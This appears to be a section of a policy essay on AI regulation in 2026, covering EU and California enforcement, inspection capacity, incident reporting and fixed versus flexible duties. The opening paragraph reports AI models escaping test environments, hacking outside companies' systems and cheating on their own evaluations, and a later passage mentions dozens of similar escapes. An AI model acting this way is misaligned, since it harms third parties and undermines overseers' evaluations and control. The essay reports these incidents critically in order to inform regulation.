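The incidents of 2026 show that serious failures can happen at firms that have a framework. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and they did it to cheat on their own evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had guessed credentials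 that it took to be within the scope of the exercise. Anthropic has reported similar incidents. These incidents don't prove that a company broke its own framework, but like Equifax's 48-hour patching rule, they show how much a policy can differ from what happens on a particular machine.

### The first enforcement

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents,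 l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). In late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

OCR usually asked for a clinic's risk analysis only after a breach. The AI Office made a better start, asking dozens of firms for information within a month of gaining the power. But Soares found legal experts doubtful about how far its powers extend. One likely reason is that the Act's duties generally begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, but the models that escaped were in internal tests.

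California had a similar gap. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI incident. The law defines a critical safety incident largely by death, injury or a raised risk of catastrophe, and a model can break into another company's servers without causing any of these. Pho also reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thought it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law than his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed.

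The state's attorney general pursued OpenAI anyway. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring they needed (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of deceptive safety claims (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). States could bring both kinds of claim long before SB 53. Iowa and Nebraska similarly used Change Healthcare's public statements about its security against it.

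Three days after the attorney general's announcement, the state published proposals for a stricter law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, testing of models by independent bodies throughout training, development and deployment, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. None of this is law yet. California proposed these changes in less than 11 months, while HHS took almost 22 years to propose a comparable change to the HIPAA Security Rule. California also had a better reason than HHS to rewrite its law, since stricter enforcement of SB 53 could not have covered an incident outside its scope.

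New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so its regulator has had nothing to enforce.

### A dozen developers and 50,000 deployers

OCR's audits reached so few clinics because there are hundreds of thousands of them. Frontier developers number perhaps a dozen. To see how much this matters, suppose that one agency has 36 inspectors, the size of the EU unit that Stan describes, and that it oversees 12 developers and 50,000 deployers. The other figures are also assumptions:

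- each inspector spends 800 hours a year on inspections, so the agency has 28,800 hours;
- inspecting a developer takes 1,200 hours, or five people for six weeks;
- inspecting a deployer takes 40 hours.

| How the agency uses its time | Inspections of each developer | A deployer's yearly odds |
|---|---|---|
| All on developers | 2 a year | None |
| Half on each | 1 a year | 1 in 139 |
| All on deployers | None | 1 in 69 |

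The assumptions could be badly wrong without changing the basic result. If a developer took 12,000 hours to inspect, the agency could still inspect each one about every five years. It would need 2,500 inspectors to inspect every deployer yearly, but a deployer's 1 in 139 odds of inspection would still be nearly 300 times higher than a covered entity's odds of an OCR audit.

The small number of AI developers favours flexible duties. Inspectors who return every year can learn how a company works, challenge its reasoning and check whether it did what it promised, much as bank examiners do. With a dozen firms, the regulator could set specific terms for each, as the FTC does in its orders. But regular examinations did not prevent the failures at Capital One, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, points out that developers hold much of the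 technical expertise. Inspectors who cannot follow a developer's safety tests can only check that the developer ran them.

Frequent inspection must also be backed by penalties large enough to deter violations. Suppose a developer gains $50 million by releasing a model a month early without finishing its tests. Even if an inspector is certain to notice, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with that gain. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover.

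Low odds of inspection and detection are a reason to give deployers fixed requirements that someone can check without a visit. If an employer saves $5,000 a year by skipping a bias test, and its odds of inspection are 1 in 69, the fine has to exceed about $347,000 to make skipping the test unprofitable, even if inspectors always notice the omission. New York City's reviewers caught one problem where the comptroller's found at least 17. At that rate the fine would have to be almost $6 million, more than ten times the city's yearly maximum as calculated earlier. The comparison is loose because a missing audit is easier to see than a flawed one, although the inspector would still have to prove that the employer needed an audit.

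A regulator could also inspect the vendors. *Null Compliance* notes that most employers lease their hiring tools, and that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's system and training data. If 200 vendors supplied the 50,000 deployers and each inspection took 120 hours, the agency could inspect every vendor every year and have 4,800 hours left. New York City put the duty on employers partly because it has no power over vendors based elsewhere. Inspecting vendors would still miss some problems, since a tool's effects depend on who applies and how much weight the employer gives its scores.

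In the EU, national authorities will police most deployers. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact points, which were due in August 2025. This figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so the other states have some time to catch up.

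### Harms that nobody has to report

Health organisations must report every large breach, which gave OCR its cases and researchers their data. But a job candidate rejected by a biased tool usually does not learn why, and nobody counts these rejections. *Null Compliance* could not determine whether New York City's Local Law 144 had reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

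Because these results are so hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer's argument seems to support flexible duties for AI. But in health care, breach reports also triggered almost all of OCR's compliance reviews. Without a similar trigger, an employer could write a poor risk plan and never have to show it to anyone. Where harms go uncounted, there is therefore a case for at least one fixed requirement, a duty to measure and report them.

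This is feasible for hiring tools, because calculating an impact ratio takes only simple arithmetic on records that an employer or its vendor probably already has. Local Law 144 went wrong by having employers publish the figures on their own websites, where good results are more likely to appear than bad ones. Confidential reports to a regulator would remove some of the legal risk of disclosure, but a court could still order the employer to produce them. There is no standard way to count many other harms, such as cases where a chatbot misled someone about their tax or medication.

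AI developers' incidents are easier to count if the law defines them simply. HIPAA generally treats improper access to unencrypted records as a breach, whether or not anyone is harmed, while SB 53's definition did not cover a break-in at another company. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The cases that Soares lists became known because the companies announced them, so the true number could be higher. A hacked company may notice an intruder, but only the developer is likely to notice a model that misbehaves inside the developer's own network.

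Even complete reporting would not make a study like Grindal's possible, because that study looked for a change in trend across hundreds of breaches. AI has a dozen developers and the technology changes every few months, so regulators will mostly have to learn from investigations of single cases.

### Safeguards that are still being invented

A regulator that requires laptop encryption can refer to a published standard and test a laptop in minutes, but no comparable test can establish that an AI model will stay inside its test environment or refuse to help build a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that many frameworks have only implicit risk thresholds, which readers must infer from the company's planned responses, such as restricting access or delaying a release. If developers cannot yet say where the limits are, legislators are unlikely to do better. A law that prescribed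 today's methods could also keep firms using them after better ones appeared.

This difference favours flexible duties more strongly for AI than it ever did for data security. But HHS heard the same argument in 1998, and encryption was still addressable in 2026, long after it had become routine. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench policies that don't work, and waiting leaves the public exposed. They propose treating SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, which works only if the evidence arrives and lawmakers act on it.

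Much of what a developer should do is also ordinary computer security. Firms have known for years how to cut a test machine off from the internet, limit who can copy sensitive files and log every access. AI companies did worst at keeping their earlier promises on protecting model weights, one of the areas where a fixed requirement would be easiest to write. OpenAI's test environment was meant to be secure, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw, so a rule requiring isolation might not have stopped them. It would at least have required OpenAI to justify connecting the test to a network.

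The gap between 18% and 54% in Stelling and colleagues' scores supports the same view. At least one company has already adopted each practice behind the 54% in its framework, so a regulator could require these practices of every company without inventing new ones. However, the scores measure commitments on paper and don't show which practices prevent harm.

### Small firms with large effects

Small hospitals have fewer large breaches, partly because they hold fewer records. An AI developer's size does not limit the harm its model can do in the same way. A company with 20 staff could train or adapt a model that helps an attacker, and thousands of people could copy it.

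How likely this is remains uncertain. The computing power needed to reach California's threshold is too expensive for most small companies, and Soares describes only incidents involving Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But the public is less likely to hear about a failure at a small developer, which California does not require to publish a framework.

If a developer's size says little about how dangerous its models are, safety duties should not be scaled to its size and resources. A small developer with a dangerous model could cite its size and costs as reasons to do less, as a clinic can under HIPAA, and it would also judge for itself how dangerous the model is. This favours fixed minimum requirements for every developer whose model passes a threshold of computing power or capability, whatever its revenue.

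Headcount is just as unreliable a measure of risk for deployers. A staffing agency with 15 employees might use leased software to screen 40,000 applicants a year, while a factory with 5,000 workers screens 500. Colorado's original AI law would probably have required a risk program and impact assessments from the factory but not from the agency. A threshold based on the number of people affected, like the FTC's, would be better.

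### Who gains from taking the risk

A developer can gain customers by releasing a model before finishing its tests, and an employer saves time with a hiring tool even if the tool is biased. Firms can profit from the risks they take with AI, as they can from using customers' data, so symbolic compliance is probably a bigger danger for AI than it was for data security. The employers that paid for bias audits and kept them private fit this pattern.

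Competition makes the problem worse for developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September 2026 essay that developers need a pause so that safety research can catch up. According to Soares, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. But any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to the others. Under a flexible duty, each company sets its own pace, so even a well-informed and well-meaning developer may take more risk than it would like. A fixed requirement that binds all of them makes it easier for each to be cautious. Thaw's security chiefs wanted a clear rule for a similar reason, so that they could show it to the people who set their budgets. The benefit to developers disappears if an important competitor is outside the law's reach, and no single state or country can be sure of covering them all.
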